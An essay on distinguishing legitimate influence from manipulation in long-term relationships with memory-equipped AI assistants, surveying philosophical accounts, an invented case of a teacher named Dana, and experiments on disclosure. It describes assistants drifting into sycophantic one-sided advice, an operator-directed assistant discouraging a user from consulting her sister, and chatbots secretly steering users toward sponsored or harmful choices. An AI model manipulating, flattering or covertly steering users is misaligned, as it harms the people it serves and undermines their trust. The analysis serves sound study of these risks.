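# Telling Legitimate Influence from Manipulation in Long-Running Relationships with AI Assistants

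## What has to be decided, and why long relationships make it harder

An AI assistant is a program that uses a large language model to answer questions, give advice and carry out tasks in conversation. Early assistants had no record of previous conversations, but the main commercial ones now keep notes on their users from one conversation to the next. Many people consult the same assistant daily about their work, their health or their families. Anyone who does so for months will end up believing, wanting and doing some things they otherwise would not have. These changes are examples of influence, which is any effect one party has on what another believes, feels, wants or does. Influence is not wrong in itself, since people ask for advice because they are ready for it to change their minds.

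Some influence is objectionable, though, even when nobody uses force, and the usual word for it is manipulation. Philosophers have argued over what the word covers since at least the 1970s. The question now matters to companies too, because the developer of an assistant has to decide which ways of changing a user's mind are acceptable, write that down as a rule, and check whether the assistant follows it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and acknowledges that researchers disagree about how to separate it from legitimate influence. This description takes a side in that disagreement, because plenty of apparent manipulation is obvious to the person being influenced.

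### Between argument and force

Rational persuasion uses reasons and evidence that the other person can examine and reject, while coercion uses force or threats that leave no reasonable alternative. Manipulation is supposed to be neither. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do something other than what she plans. His reasons have failed to persuade her, and he is unwilling to force her. He can still make her feel guilty about her choice, nag her, or make her doubt her own judgment so that she relies on his, which people now call gaslighting. These tactics leave the choice with Tonya but give her no better reason to do what Irving wants.

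An assistant could do all of this in text. It could express disappointment when a user drops a plan, raise the subject again every morning, or remind the user how badly their last independent decision turned out.

A list of forbidden tactics would not be enough, because the same tactic can be manipulative in one setting and fair in another. If Tonya is planning something seriously wrong, making her feel guilty about it may be no more than moral criticism. The tactics also work in different ways. Some use pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, in a 1986 book on informed consent, imagine a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced that the drug is the best course but takes it to stay on good terms. Cases like this suggest a scale that runs from persuasion, which involves no pressure, through manipulation to coercion.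 But exaggerating the merits of one option and playing down the other also looks like manipulation, and it has no obvious place on this scale because it puts no pressure on anybody.

It is also too broad to call all influence manipulation if it is neither persuasion nor coercion. A person who dresses up for a job interview hopes to make an impression that one day's clothes do little to justify. Graphic pictures of smokers' lungs may help a smoker quit without giving them any new information. Few people would call either manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if someone accepts this definition and also holds that manipulation is always wrong, rational persuasion becomes the only legitimate influence. An assistant following that rule could not comfort a grieving user before discussing funeral costs.

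### Two questions that are easy to confuse

The entry separates an identification question from an evaluation question. The first is which influences are manipulative, and the second is when and why manipulation is wrong. People often confuse the two and decide whether there was manipulation by whether they approve of the result. The philosopher Allen Wood recommends against making wrongness part of the definition of manipulation, as it is part of the definition of murder. In his view, an argument about whether an act was wrong should start from facts about what happened, and a word that already implies the act was wrong cannot supply them.

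An act may be manipulative and also justified. Suppose Tonya has hidden a bomb in a city and Irving, now an interrogator, plays on her emotions until she reveals where it is. Hardly anyone thinks he should have refrained, so few people defend the view that manipulation is wrong whatever the consequences. A milder view is that manipulation always counts against an act but other considerations can outweigh it. On this view, Irving should still have got the location honestly if he could. An even milder view is that manipulation is only presumed wrong, and that in some settings the presumption lapses completely, as with a feint in football. Marcia Baron combines these last two views, arguing that the presumption sometimes lapses and that, where it doesn't, other considerations can still outweigh the wrong.

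Manipulation often harms people, but harm does not seem to fully explain why it is wrong, because manipulation can also benefit people. For example, Tonya has left an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and Irving uses a manipulative trick to keep her away. He may well have done right on balance, but it still seems that helping her without the trick would have been better. If harm were the whole explanation, there would be nothing to regret. Other explanations are that manipulation damages a person's autonomy, or that it is disrespectful to operate someone as if they were a device.

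Patricia Greenspan's suggestion bears more directly on long relationships. She holds that wrongful manipulation violates the terms of the relationship in which it happens, and those terms vary. A customer expects a salesman to push the more expensive model, but a patient would be right to feel betrayed if a doctor pushed the more expensive treatment. It is much less clear what a user may expect of an assistant after nine months of daily conversation, partly because the assistant may act as tutor, secretary and confidant in one afternoon.

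### What a lasting assistant adds

Many of the philosophers' examples are single episodes involving one patient and one drug. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025), in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*, draw on social psychology to explain what makes a series of exchanges a relationship. Each party's behaviour affects how things go for the other, neither could be replaced without changing the relationship's character, and past exchanges shape later ones. They thought that assistants at the time mostly lacked these features because sessions usually started afresh.

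That has changed quickly. ChatGPT's first memory feature, in April 2024, mainly recorded what users explicitly asked it to remember. OpenAI's 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes a background process that builds a picture of the user from many past conversations, for hundreds of millions of people and over several years. Users can read a summary of that picture and correct it. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, memory is on by default on Claude's personal plans and covers the user's role, projects, and the people and places in their life. It leaves out health, religion and politics unless the user opts in. Users can inspect, edit or delete memories, but deleting a conversation does not delete the memories that came from it.

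Most of this is useful. A photographer who asks what flash to buy gets an answer that fits the camera they own. But a record of what a person likes can also show which arguments work on them. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) compares assistants with social media feeds. A feed mostly selects and orders existing posts, whereas an assistant can write a new justification to meet the objection a user has just made, and the user's reaction then shapes the next reply. An assistant can also ask questions and later adapt to the answers. The paper hypothesizes that this feedback loop is tighter than a feed's but does not measure it. There is some evidence of one bad result. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that in some models, though not all, memory profiles were associated with more sycophancy, the tendency to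 agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy.

Trust and disclosure tend to grow with use, whether or not the assistant has memory. In *Living with AI Companions* (2026), people who used chatbots more intensively at the start of the study disclosed more about themselves at the follow-up. This is a correlation, and people with more to confide may use chatbots more. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a five-day randomised trial with 992 participants, found that closeness depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation, so switching memory off would probably not stop closeness from growing. Greater trust gives later advice more weight. Bengio and colleagues report that people who talk to AI systems for longer, and in more personal ways, are more likely to find the systems' writing persuasive.

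*We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) points out that a relationship with an AI system always involves at least one third party, the developer, whose goals may differ from the user's. Often there is also an operator, a business that deploys the developer's model in its own product and gives it instructions. Developers commonly train models on people's approval of the models' replies, which may reward a model for manipulating those people.

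All this makes the influence both stronger and harder to judge. Li and colleagues imagine a user who keeps asking whether some disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule, so a reviewer who reads any one reply will pass it. Over many sessions, however, the assistant repeatedly validates the same account and learns which explanations the user accepts. Any problem lies in the cumulative influence, the combined effect of many exchanges whose individual effects may be too small to notice. Whether a reviewer finds it depends on the unit of assessment, the stretch of conduct being judged: a message, a conversation or the whole relationship. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) write in *Long-term Measurements* that research on manipulative chatbots has so far concentrated on what shows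 within a session. They consider persuasion spread across sessions harder to detect.

Even the whole history can leave the assistant's influence unclear. If a user becomes isolated over a year, the assistant may have contributed to the isolation, or the user may have turned to it because they were already lonely, or both. The user's requests are also ambiguous evidence, because what someone asks for in the eighth month partly reflects the replies of the first seven. An assistant that gives people exactly what they ask for may therefore be serving wants it helped create. Kirk and colleagues criticise alignment research for treating preferences as fixed before the interaction begins. Li and colleagues, however, warn against treating every change in a user as damage. People become more confident with an assistant's help, or manage a task they had been avoiding, and a test that flagged all such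 changes would be useless.

### The case of Dana

In an invented case, a teacher named Dana has about 200 conversations over nine months with an assistant that has memory. At the start, she wants to keep her job, and she talks over problems at work with her sister and a colleague. By the end, she has resigned to start a business, discusses her decisions only with the assistant, and is glad about how things have gone. There are four versions of what happened in between.

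In version A, the assistant gave her balanced evidence about teaching and about running a business, and told her what it thought when she asked.

In version B, everything the assistant told Dana was true, and nobody had instructed it to favour resignation. But she gave higher ratings to replies that made leaving sound attractive, and over the months the assistant mentioned facts in favour of resigning increasingly often compared with facts against.

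In Version C, the operator wanted to keep Dana's subscription. Whenever she mentioned asking someone else, the assistant warmly discouraged it. It might say that her sister meant well but had never really understood what Dana was capable of.

In version D, Dana asked the assistant early on to press her to resign. She still wanted to keep her job at the time, but told the assistant she suspected this was only because she was afraid of leaving. The assistant did as she asked, and was one-sided about it.

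Most readers will feel that these versions differ morally, and probably that C is the worst. A reviewer who saw only a few messages could easily rank them wrongly. Many replies in B would look just like replies in A, and the messages in D would look the most manipulative to anyone who had not seen Dana's request.

At the end of the nine months, Dana has the same beliefs and habits in all four versions. She has resigned, relies on the assistant and is satisfied, so the outcome cannot show whether the assistant manipulated her. How the business does later cannot show it either. If it failed within a year because of a recession, the balanced advice in A would still not be manipulation, and if it made her rich, the operator in C would still have had the assistant steer her away from her sister to protect a subscription. Her satisfaction is also weak evidence, because in B and C she does not know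 how the assistant influenced her, and the satisfaction itself came from the 200 conversations in question.

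## First test: does the influence impair the user's reasoning?

Dana ends up in the same position in all four versions, so any moral difference between them must come from how the assistant influenced her. The most popular proposal is that manipulation bypasses or damages a person's ability to weigh reasons, whereas rational persuasion works through it. Lawrence Stern wrote in 1974 of "subverting or by-passing" a person's rational or moral capacities, and *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025) finds the same idea throughout the later literature. Accounts based on this idea differ a good deal, and the simplest are easy to refute.

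### Influence that goes around reasoning

Taken literally, bypassing reasoning means producing behaviour without any input from deliberation. A subliminal message that made people want a soft drink would do this, but such messages almost certainly don't work as well as many people believe. The philosopher Eric Cave describes another way to bypass reasoning. He distinguishes a person's conscious concerns from motives the person is unaware of, and defines "motive manipulation" as influence that works through the unconscious motives.

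Cave doesn't claim that all manipulation is like this, and most of it isn't. When Irving nags Tonya or makes her feel guilty, Tonya is still deliberating, and her guilt or annoyance is one of the things she weighs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the literal reading would count none of Irving's tactics as manipulation. That reading would also exclude nearly anything an assistant could do in text, because users read the messages and think about them. A milder reading, which requires only that the person not notice the influence, amounts to a different test.

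Joseph Raz offers a looser definition, in which manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This covers guilt and nagging, but it is unclear what counts as perverting. If any non-rational influence does, then the pictures of smokers' lungs and the interview clothes are manipulation after all. So is asking people to imagine themselves on the receiving end of what they are planning, as appeals to the Golden Rule do. Cohen adds a friendly pat on a colleague's shoulder, and argues that the problem extends to language itself. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sneer, and the listener works out which from the speaker's manner, which is not a reason anyone could assess. If every such cue bypasses reason, then all speech is manipulative, even that of an assistant that writes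 only in premises and conclusions, because its writing would still have a tone.

One reply is to broaden the definition of reasoning to include fitting emotions. The lung pictures then pass the test, because fear is a sensible response to lung cancer. But we would then have to distinguish fitting emotional appeals from manipulative ones, which is very close to the original question.

### Influence that uses reasoning

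Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that manipulation does not have to bypass a person's reasoning. In his example, a presidential candidate who is very sceptical about God quotes Scripture at rallies to attract religious conservatives, who infer that he is like them and vote for him. Gorin thinks the candidate has manipulated these voters, even though the plan works only if they draw that inference.

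Perhaps he subverted their reasoning instead. Gorin tries several definitions of subverting and finds a counterexample to each:

- Subverting might mean stirring up a state, such as fear, that stops someone thinking clearly. But a doctor who wants a ninety-year-old patient to give up an expensive treatment can tell her that 10 percent of patients do not survive it, instead of telling her that 90 percent do. She had insisted on the treatment and now finds it too risky. The doctor only exploited a bias she already had.
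- It might mean keeping reasoning from serving the person's own ends and values, by whatever route. But suppose that Jacques believes life would be pointless without God, and his cousin James stands to inherit from him. James presents the best arguments against God's existence, intending Jacques to kill himself, and Jacques does. Given what Jacques believed, his reasoning worked perfectly well.
- It might mean keeping people from what they really have reason to do, whatever they happen to believe. Against this, Gorin imagines a man who plans to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months' time. To make sure of being believed, he spends the two months giving his victim sensible advice, sound arguments and facts that are easy to check. Then he has to leave the country and never tells the lie.

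The last case matters most for long relationships. All the advice was good, and the victim did well to follow it. But if the victim later read the man's diary, they could reasonably conclude that he had manipulated them for two months. If Gorin is right, a reviewer could read every message in a relationship, find only good advice, and still miss the manipulation.

Gorin's own view is that manipulation "deliberately fails to track reasons". As Cohen sets it out, the influencer acts deliberately and without coercion, and one of four further conditions holds:

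1. The influencer believes the other person lacks sufficient reason to do the thing.
2. The influencer believes the person has sufficient reason, but that is not what motivates the influencer.
3. The person's reason does motivate the influencer, who nevertheless leads them to act on a different one.
4. The influencer uses means that do not reliably track reasons, such as framing or background music.

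The doctor meets the fourth condition, and the man with the diary meets the second.

Two other philosophers, Jason Hanna and Massimo Renzo, still tie manipulation to impaired reasoning. Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that make a person's deliberation worse. On this view, the pat on the shoulder is harmless. Renzo holds that a manipulator exploits someone's capacity to act on reasons in order to undermine their efforts to respond to those reasons, so that their own agency works against them. Manipulation can then succeed when the person fails to do what they have reason to do, or when they do it for the wrong reason. So the assistant could have manipulated Dana even if resigning was the right choice. But the two months of good advice are awkward for both views, because nobody's deliberation got worse.

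All these accounts need to specify whether a person's reasons are the ones they recognise or the ones they really have, and whether those reasons are moral or merely prudential. One of Cohen's more specific objections is that Gorin's first condition seems to cover teachers who knowingly give students a rough, inaccurate explanation because the accurate one would make no sense yet. People don't usually call that manipulation, and an assistant used as a tutor would often have to do it.

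Cohen also asks what the definition implies about ulterior motives. In one example, Dina asks David whether she should go to a party. He truthfully tells her about the useful people she could meet there, while hoping that she will bring a friend he is attracted to. This seems innocent, but if David had approached Dina himself, knowing that she was interested in him, the same truthful advice would seem manipulative. Gorin's definition doesn't explain why it should matter who started the conversation, so anyone applying it must already have a sense of which motives are relevant. This is a serious difficulty with commercial assistants, since their developers nearly always have a business reason for wanting the advice to be good.

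### Faulty beliefs, feelings and attention

Another group of accounts treats manipulation as trickery. In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulating someone as trying to move their beliefs, desires or emotions further from certain ideals. The ideals are that beliefs are true, that desires agree with what the person thinks they have most reason to do, and that emotions fit the situation and draw attention to what is important in it.

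Noggle also holds that people making a decision should ideally attend to all the true beliefs relevant to it, and to no others. Much of Iago's manipulation in *Othello* violates this ideal. For example, he exaggerates the importance of a misplaced handkerchief, though it really was misplaced. Leaving out relevant facts can also violate the ideal. Noggle's example is a charity that collects for a good cause but doesn't mention how much of the money goes to overheads, including large salaries for administrators and fund-raisers.

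Emotions can skew attention too. Jack and Jill are deciding whose family to visit for the holidays, and Jill is worried that her employer may lay people off. Jack reminds her of the possible layoffs because he can bully her into agreeing with him when she is anxious. The layoffs are a real possibility, but they have nothing to do with the holidays. An assistant with months of notes on a user's worries would have the information to do the same.

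On Noggle's account, the same technique can be innocent or manipulative, depending on whether the speaker means to move the listener towards the ideal or away from it. Describing starving children in vivid detail is acceptable if the speaker wants the listener to give their suffering its proper weight, but manipulative if the speaker wants to distract the listener from something more relevant.

Claudia Mills defends a similar view, on which a manipulator knowingly offers bad reasons disguised as good ones and judges a reason by whether it works. Gorin agrees with her about how manipulators judge reasons but thinks this point undermines the rest of her account, because someone who cares only about what works will use good reasons whenever those work better. Noggle objects that some manipulators, such as people who sulk, offer no reasons at all.

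Anne Barnhill's definition adds that manipulation makes someone fall short of the ideals in ways that typically are not in their self-interest, or probably are not in the present context. A harmless illusion that cheers somebody up would then not count as manipulation. The trick Irving played for Tonya's own good might not count either, though Barnhill could answer that tricks of that kind typically harm people. Whether that is true depends on how broadly one describes the kind of trick.

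### Faulty by whose standard?

There is no agreed procedure for deciding which facts are relevant to a choice or how much anger a situation calls for. Noggle therefore considers three possible standards: what is actually ideal, what the person being influenced thinks is ideal, and what the influencer thinks is ideal for that person. He chooses the influencer's view.

He first argues that manipulation should work like lying, in that people lie when they assert what they don't believe, even if it turns out to be true. He also argues, on practical grounds, that it makes little sense to forbid people to do something if they cannot tell when they are doing it. Influencers can at least know what they themselves think is true and relevant.

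Noggle accepts that, on this view, a sincere racist who stirs up racial fears is not manipulating anybody, because he thinks the fears are appropriate. The same is true of an advertiser who believes the advertisement. Noggle says that such people may deserve severe criticism, and that the sincere racist may even be worse than someone who only pretends to be one, but that they have a different vice. Hanna prefers the factual standard, on which inducing an unfounded fear can be manipulative even if the influencer shares it. Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

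This choice matters a lot for assistants. The influencer's standard requires some fact about what the assistant takes to be true and relevant. If training on users' approval had changed what a model treats as relevant as well as what it says, the model would resemble the sincere advertiser, and its influence would be acceptable by this standard. Noggle's choice makes sense for judging a person's character. The factual standard seems better for deciding whether an assistant may influence people in a certain way, because the model's sincerity would not correct a user's distorted picture. But someone would then have to say what an undistorted picture would contain.

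### The Mistake Account

Trickery does not explain why someone who sees exactly what is going on may still give in to nagging or emotional blackmail. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle explains these cases as akrasia, which means acting against one's own better judgment. Noggle's book *Manipulation* (2025) develops this into the Mistake Account, which defines manipulation as influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake, either a faulty state of mind or an akratic choice.

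Cohen denies that someone has to make a mistake to be manipulated. In one of his examples, a couple are discussing a camping trip that one of them doesn't want, and the other calls out to the children, "Who wants to go on a camping trip?" The children cheer. The reluctant parent correctly judges that going is now better than disappointing them. This parent understands the situation and chooses sensibly, but their partner has still manipulated them.

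In another of Cohen's cases, Daphne wants Gabby to choose option D rather than A, because D would benefit Daphne. Gabby is indifferent between the two. Daphne leads her to D in small steps, first explaining the advantages of B, which Gabby reasonably chooses. From B, C seems sensible, and after a while so does D. Daphne gives her relevant arguments throughout. Gabby makes no mistake at any step, and none overall, since she never minded ending up with D. Cohen says Daphne has still used her as a pawn.

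Noggle might reply that Gabby did have a faulty belief, because she mistook one plan for several separate pieces of advice, and this affected how far she should have trusted them. Cohen's general view is that people need not disclose all their intentions, so keeping quiet about them is often not deceptive. That is convincing for a shopkeeper, but less so for an adviser whom someone consults every day and expects to be impartial. The case therefore doesn't refute the Mistake Account, but it shows that the mistake may be about the adviser, and checking the advice itself would not reveal that kind of mistake.

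However, widening the idea of a mistake risks condemning harmless influence too. Some cafeterias put healthy food at eye level so that more people will take it. Noggle holds that customers who choose the salad because it is at eye level fall short of an ideal of rationality. Cohen thinks that paying most attention to the food in front of you is sensible when you have a short lunch break, and that a standard strict enough to call this a mistake would also condemn dressing well for a job interview.

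He concludes that what counts as leading someone astray depends on the norms of the particular relationship, and doubts that any definition can capture them. People have had a long time to develop such norms for friends and doctors, but very little time to develop them for AI assistants. The dispute continues. In *Manipulation*, an editorial for the Journal of Practical Ethics, De Marco and Davies introduce a debate between Noggle and Cohen and promise comments from four other philosophers in March 2027.

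### Dana's versions A and B

Under nearly all the accounts, the balanced advice in version A is not manipulation. The exception is Gorin's second condition, under which it could be manipulation if the developer trained the assistant to be balanced only because people keep paying for advice they trust. Hardly anyone would call that manipulation if the developer never planned to deceive anyone. This supports Cohen's complaint that the definition cannot identify the motives that matter.

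Version B, with its true but increasingly one-sided facts, is harder. Mills's account hardly applies because each fact was a genuine reason, although one could treat the months of conversation as a single argument that left out most of the other side. Gorin's fourth condition fits better because the selection followed Dana's ratings, which reflected what she liked hearing and were a poor guide to the strength of the case. On Renzo's account, if Dana resigned because the case looked stronger than it was, she acted for the wrong reason even if resigning was right.

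Noggle's ideal for attention applies most directly to version B. The arguments for staying were relevant, but Dana heard them less and less. The Mistake Account gives the same result if lopsided attention counts as a mistake. By Cohen's cafeteria argument, it may not, since Dana sensibly trusted a usually reliable adviser. Her reasoning may have been sound, with the problem lying in the information she was given. "Impaired reasoning" is therefore a misleading name for what happened in B, and a reviewer who looked only for errors in Dana's thinking could miss the problem.

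On Barnhill's account, we would also have to ask whether the skew was against Dana's interests. If her business was a good idea, that might excuse the skew. But one-sided evidence is typically against people's interests when they are making a large and risky decision, so B could still count as manipulation.

As stated, these accounts also require intent. For Gorin, a manipulator acts deliberately; for Hanna and Renzo, intentionally; and Noggle's 1996 paper requires an attempt to lead someone astray. Nobody told the assistant in B to favour resignation. B therefore has the effect of manipulation without being manipulation, unless a program can itself have such an intent or, as Michael Klenk proposes, carelessness is enough. A developer would have good reason to prevent that effect either way.

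### What an assessor would have to know

Noggle admits that his test is hard to apply even to people. Suppose Smith makes Jones very angry. To tell whether Smith was manipulating Jones, an observer has to know how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, how angry Smith thinks Jones already is, and what effect Smith expects to have. Noggle doubts that strangers can usually find this out, so he recommends encouraging people to examine their own intentions rather than setting up a system of blame and punishment.

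Under the factual standard, an assessor can ignore Smith's opinions but needs to know more about Jones. In Dana's case, anyone can read in the transcript which facts the assistant mentioned and check whether they were true. But the transcript doesn't show which facts were relevant to her decision or how much weight each deserved, and two experienced careers advisers might well disagree about both.

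The assessor would also need to know what Dana was paying attention to at the start. If fear had kept her from seriously considering a change, a series of facts in favour of leaving could have brought her closer to a balanced view, and on Noggle's account that would be counselling. A one-sided set of messages is therefore not enough to show manipulation, and an even split is not enough to rule it out, because the arguments on the two sides may not be equally strong. The assistant's omissions also distorted Dana's picture more once she stopped talking to her sister and her colleague, who could have supplied what it left out.

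The influencer's standard requires evidence of what the model treats as relevant when it is not responding to Dana's preferences. One rough method is to describe her situation to the same model without her history, ask what she should consider, and compare the answer with what the assistant told her over the months. If the new answer gave much more space to the risks of resigning, that would suggest that her ratings had changed the advice from what the model would usually give. If the two matched, the advice could still be skewed, because training on other people's ratings might have biased both in the same way.

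## Second test: is the influence hidden?

Dana could read every message in version B without noticing that the facts in them leaned towards resignation. Some philosophers think manipulation consists in this kind of ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits an early version of the idea to the political theorist Alan Ware, who held in 1981 that manipulated people do not know or understand how someone is influencing them. In 2005, Alan Strudler held that it is manipulation to change people's behaviour through a chain of events that works "only because the person is unaware of that chain", but he did not claim that all manipulation is like this.

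Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, do make the stronger claim. They define manipulating people as "intentionally and covertly influencing their decision-making" by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person isn't conscious of it and couldn't easily become aware of it by trying to work out what was affecting the decision. Without the second condition, any influence would be covert whenever someone wasn't paying attention.

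Hiddenness separates manipulation from persuasion and coercion, which happen in the open. People who gave in to an argument or a threat can say afterwards why they acted, but people who discover they were manipulated realise that they misunderstood their own motives, and they feel played. Susser and colleagues think manipulation damages autonomy by being hidden, because people can allow for an influence only if they know about it. Lying is one way to hide an influence, but there are others. They consider the cafeteria's eye-level salad plausibly manipulative, since its placement is meant to work unnoticed. A nutrition label isn't manipulative, because everyone can see what it is for.

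This test is easier to apply than the previous one because a reviewer only has to decide what Dana knew and could easily have found out, not which facts were relevant to her choice and how much each should have counted. But "easily" is vague. If her chat history contains all 200 conversations, she could count the arguments on each side, but that is hardly easy, since it would take her days and she would first have to suspect something.

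### What exactly is hidden

Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, note that the hidden element could be the influencer's intentions, the process or the outcome. In a long relationship, it helps to distinguish four things that Dana might not know:

- She might not know that any influence is taking place, and think that she is only looking things up.
- She might know that the assistant affects her thinking but not know its method. In version B, she doesn't know that her own ratings determine which facts she hears.
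- She might not know its purpose. In version C, she can see the assistant discouraging her from asking her sister, but she can't see that the operator is protecting a subscription.
- She might not know the total over time. Even if she understood each message perfectly, she could be unaware of how far nine months of them had moved her.

Influence isn't hidden just because the person doesn't understand how it works. Smokers know why there is a picture of a diseased lung on the packet, even though few could explain how disgust at it changes behaviour.

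Ignorance of the purpose is more serious, and two philosophers build their definitions on it. Radim Belohrad holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones. Gregory Whitfield's definition requires methods that obscure the manipulator's intentions and make them deniable. On both views, people who know someone is trying to influence them may still see no reason to resist if they are wrong about why. This describes version C well. Dana hears a kind remark about her sister and doesn't treat it as she would a sales pitch. If she challenged the remark, it could pass as sympathy.

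Neither definition covers version B, in which there is no secret intention behind the displayed one. Dana doesn't know the method or the total. Susser and colleagues would probably agree that the influence in B is hidden, but they also require the influencer to hide it intentionally, which nobody did in B.

### Manipulation in plain view

The main objection is that a lot of manipulation isn't hidden. Teenagers who nag their parents for a new phone don't hide what they're doing or why, and neither do people who press a friend to smoke. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, collects more cases. In one, from Anne Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, a city her father thinks is too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, until she feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, from Moti Gorin, two colleagues are competing for a promotion, and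 one is a recovering alcoholic. Her rival drinks in front of her, keeps offering her drinks, and makes no secret of wanting her to relapse. She relapses and loses the promotion.

Susser and colleagues suspect that cases like these are usually failed attempts at covert influence. On their view, we call people manipulative because they often try to manipulate, but strictly speaking they succeed only when the other person is unaware of it. That may be right about some guilt trips, but it seems wrong about nagging, which depends on the other person noticing. Whitfield can reply that manipulators need only be able to plausibly deny their intentions, but a nagging teenager couldn't do that and doesn't need to.

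Jongepier and Klenk mention two further replies. One is to reclassify open pressure as coercion, but Janice had a reasonable alternative, which was to go to New York. The other is that people may know in the abstract that someone is manipulating them but lose sight of it while absorbed in the conversation. This seems true to life, and it matters for assistants because a user may have read several articles about chatbots that flatter people and not think of any of them while describing a quarrel late at night. But this reply doesn't account for Janice's case, since she could have been fully aware of what her father was doing as he did it.

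Another of Klenk's objections doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions about these cases. If manipulation has to be hidden, then a car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride isn't manipulating a buyer who sees through it. The verdict then depends on the buyer's alertness or luck, when it should depend on what the salesman did. Requiring manipulation to be hidden also suggests that people who could have seen through the trick are partly at fault, and it encourages governments to educate the public instead of regulating the manipulators.

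Susser and colleagues have a partial answer, since they say that attempted covertness is central to manipulation. The salesman tried to hide his influence whether or not the buyer noticed, and a rule can forbid attempts. But Klenk's worry about policy remains, because a company could attach a notice to its assistant and claim that nothing the assistant did afterwards was hidden.

### What happens when people are told

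A notice that an assistant may influence its users is true of every assistant, so users can't learn from it how much they are being influenced or in what direction. Several experiments in 2026 tested whether different kinds of notices make people harder to influence.

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict in their lives with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable. One group saw no label, and a second saw a banner stating that the chatbot was AI. The third group's banner added that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the fourth group's also said that this harms relationships and well-being. The two stronger warnings slightly lowered trust in the chatbot, but no label reliably changed how right people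 thought they had been or how willing they were to repair the conflict. The researchers suggest that this is because people felt just as understood and cared for despite the warnings, or because they assumed the warning applied to others.

More specific information worked better in an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026). In it, 1,500 UK adults had a short conversation with a chatbot that used facts and evidence to argue for a policy and was instructed not to reveal its goal. Without any notice, their support for the policy rose by an average of 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. With a prominent AI label, it rose by about as much, 13.1 points. Nearly everyone in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them no new information. A third group saw the label together with the chatbot's actual instructions,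 including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its aim. Their support rose by 6.3 points, about half as much. This design can't separate the effects of the different parts of the disclosure.

The largest reduction came from a system that commented on the conversation as it happened. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 people sought advice from an agent that was secretly steering them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. After the agent's third reply, about half of them saw a warning, followed by a tag under each later reply that was manipulative. They could open a tagged reply to see the manipulative words highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it. A summary counted the tactics used across the conversation. People without these disclosures moved 15.3 points towards the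 agent's position on a 100-point scale, compared with 3.3 points for people who had them, a reduction of 78 percent. Even with the disclosures, people disputed the agent's claims about six times as often as they questioned its motives.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found that even specific disclosure did little to reduce a chatbot's influence. They had 2,012 regular readers of e-books choose one to keep, after secretly marking a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. With an ordinary search engine that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4 percent of participants chose one. With a chatbot instructed to promote them, 61.2 percent did. Warning people beforehand and labelling each sponsored book lowered the chatbot's figure only to 55.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Perhaps people didn't mind because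 a sponsored book can still be good, whereas nobody wants advice from an agent with a harmful agenda.

When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, only 14.6 percent of participants reported noticing any bias, but the share who chose a sponsored book also fell to 40.7 percent. Hiding its intent made the chatbot less persuasive, so a better-hidden influence is not necessarily a stronger one.

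### Disclosure over nine months

Each of these experiments lasted a single session. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that the effect of a disclosure may weaken as people get used to it, and someone who had seen the same notice 200 times might well stop reading it. They also note that a statement of purpose depends on what the deployer chooses to report. In version C, the operator could describe its purpose accurately in one sentence, but it has the most reason not to. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

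In Version B, there is no instruction to quote. If Dana asked the assistant whether it was trying to make her resign, it could truthfully answer no. It might also be unable to report the trend, because it may see only the current conversation and a short profile of Dana, her job and her plans, with no record of how often it argued for each side in the spring. Someone with the full logs could count. At the start of the nine months, there was no trend to report, so anyone warning Dana could have told her only that assistants tend to drift towards what users like to hear. Ibrahim and colleagues found a very similar warning ineffective.

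The summary Smith and colleagues designed is closer to what Dana would need. If she learned that the assistant had given her forty reasons to leave since January and nine to stay, she would know the direction and rough size of the imbalance. However, their system covered one conversation and took the tactics and incentives from a plan the agent wrote before each reply. The assistant in B had no such plan. When Smith and colleagues tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with either.

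### Would the influence survive an explanation?

Since real disclosure is often late, vague or impossible, a reviewer can instead ask whether the influence would still have worked if someone had explained it to the user. This question follows from Strudler's idea that some influence works only because people are unaware of it. The reviewer can also ask whether the influencer would be content for the user to hear the explanation, which is similar to a question in Anthropic's constitution. These two questions make up the counterfactual disclosure test.

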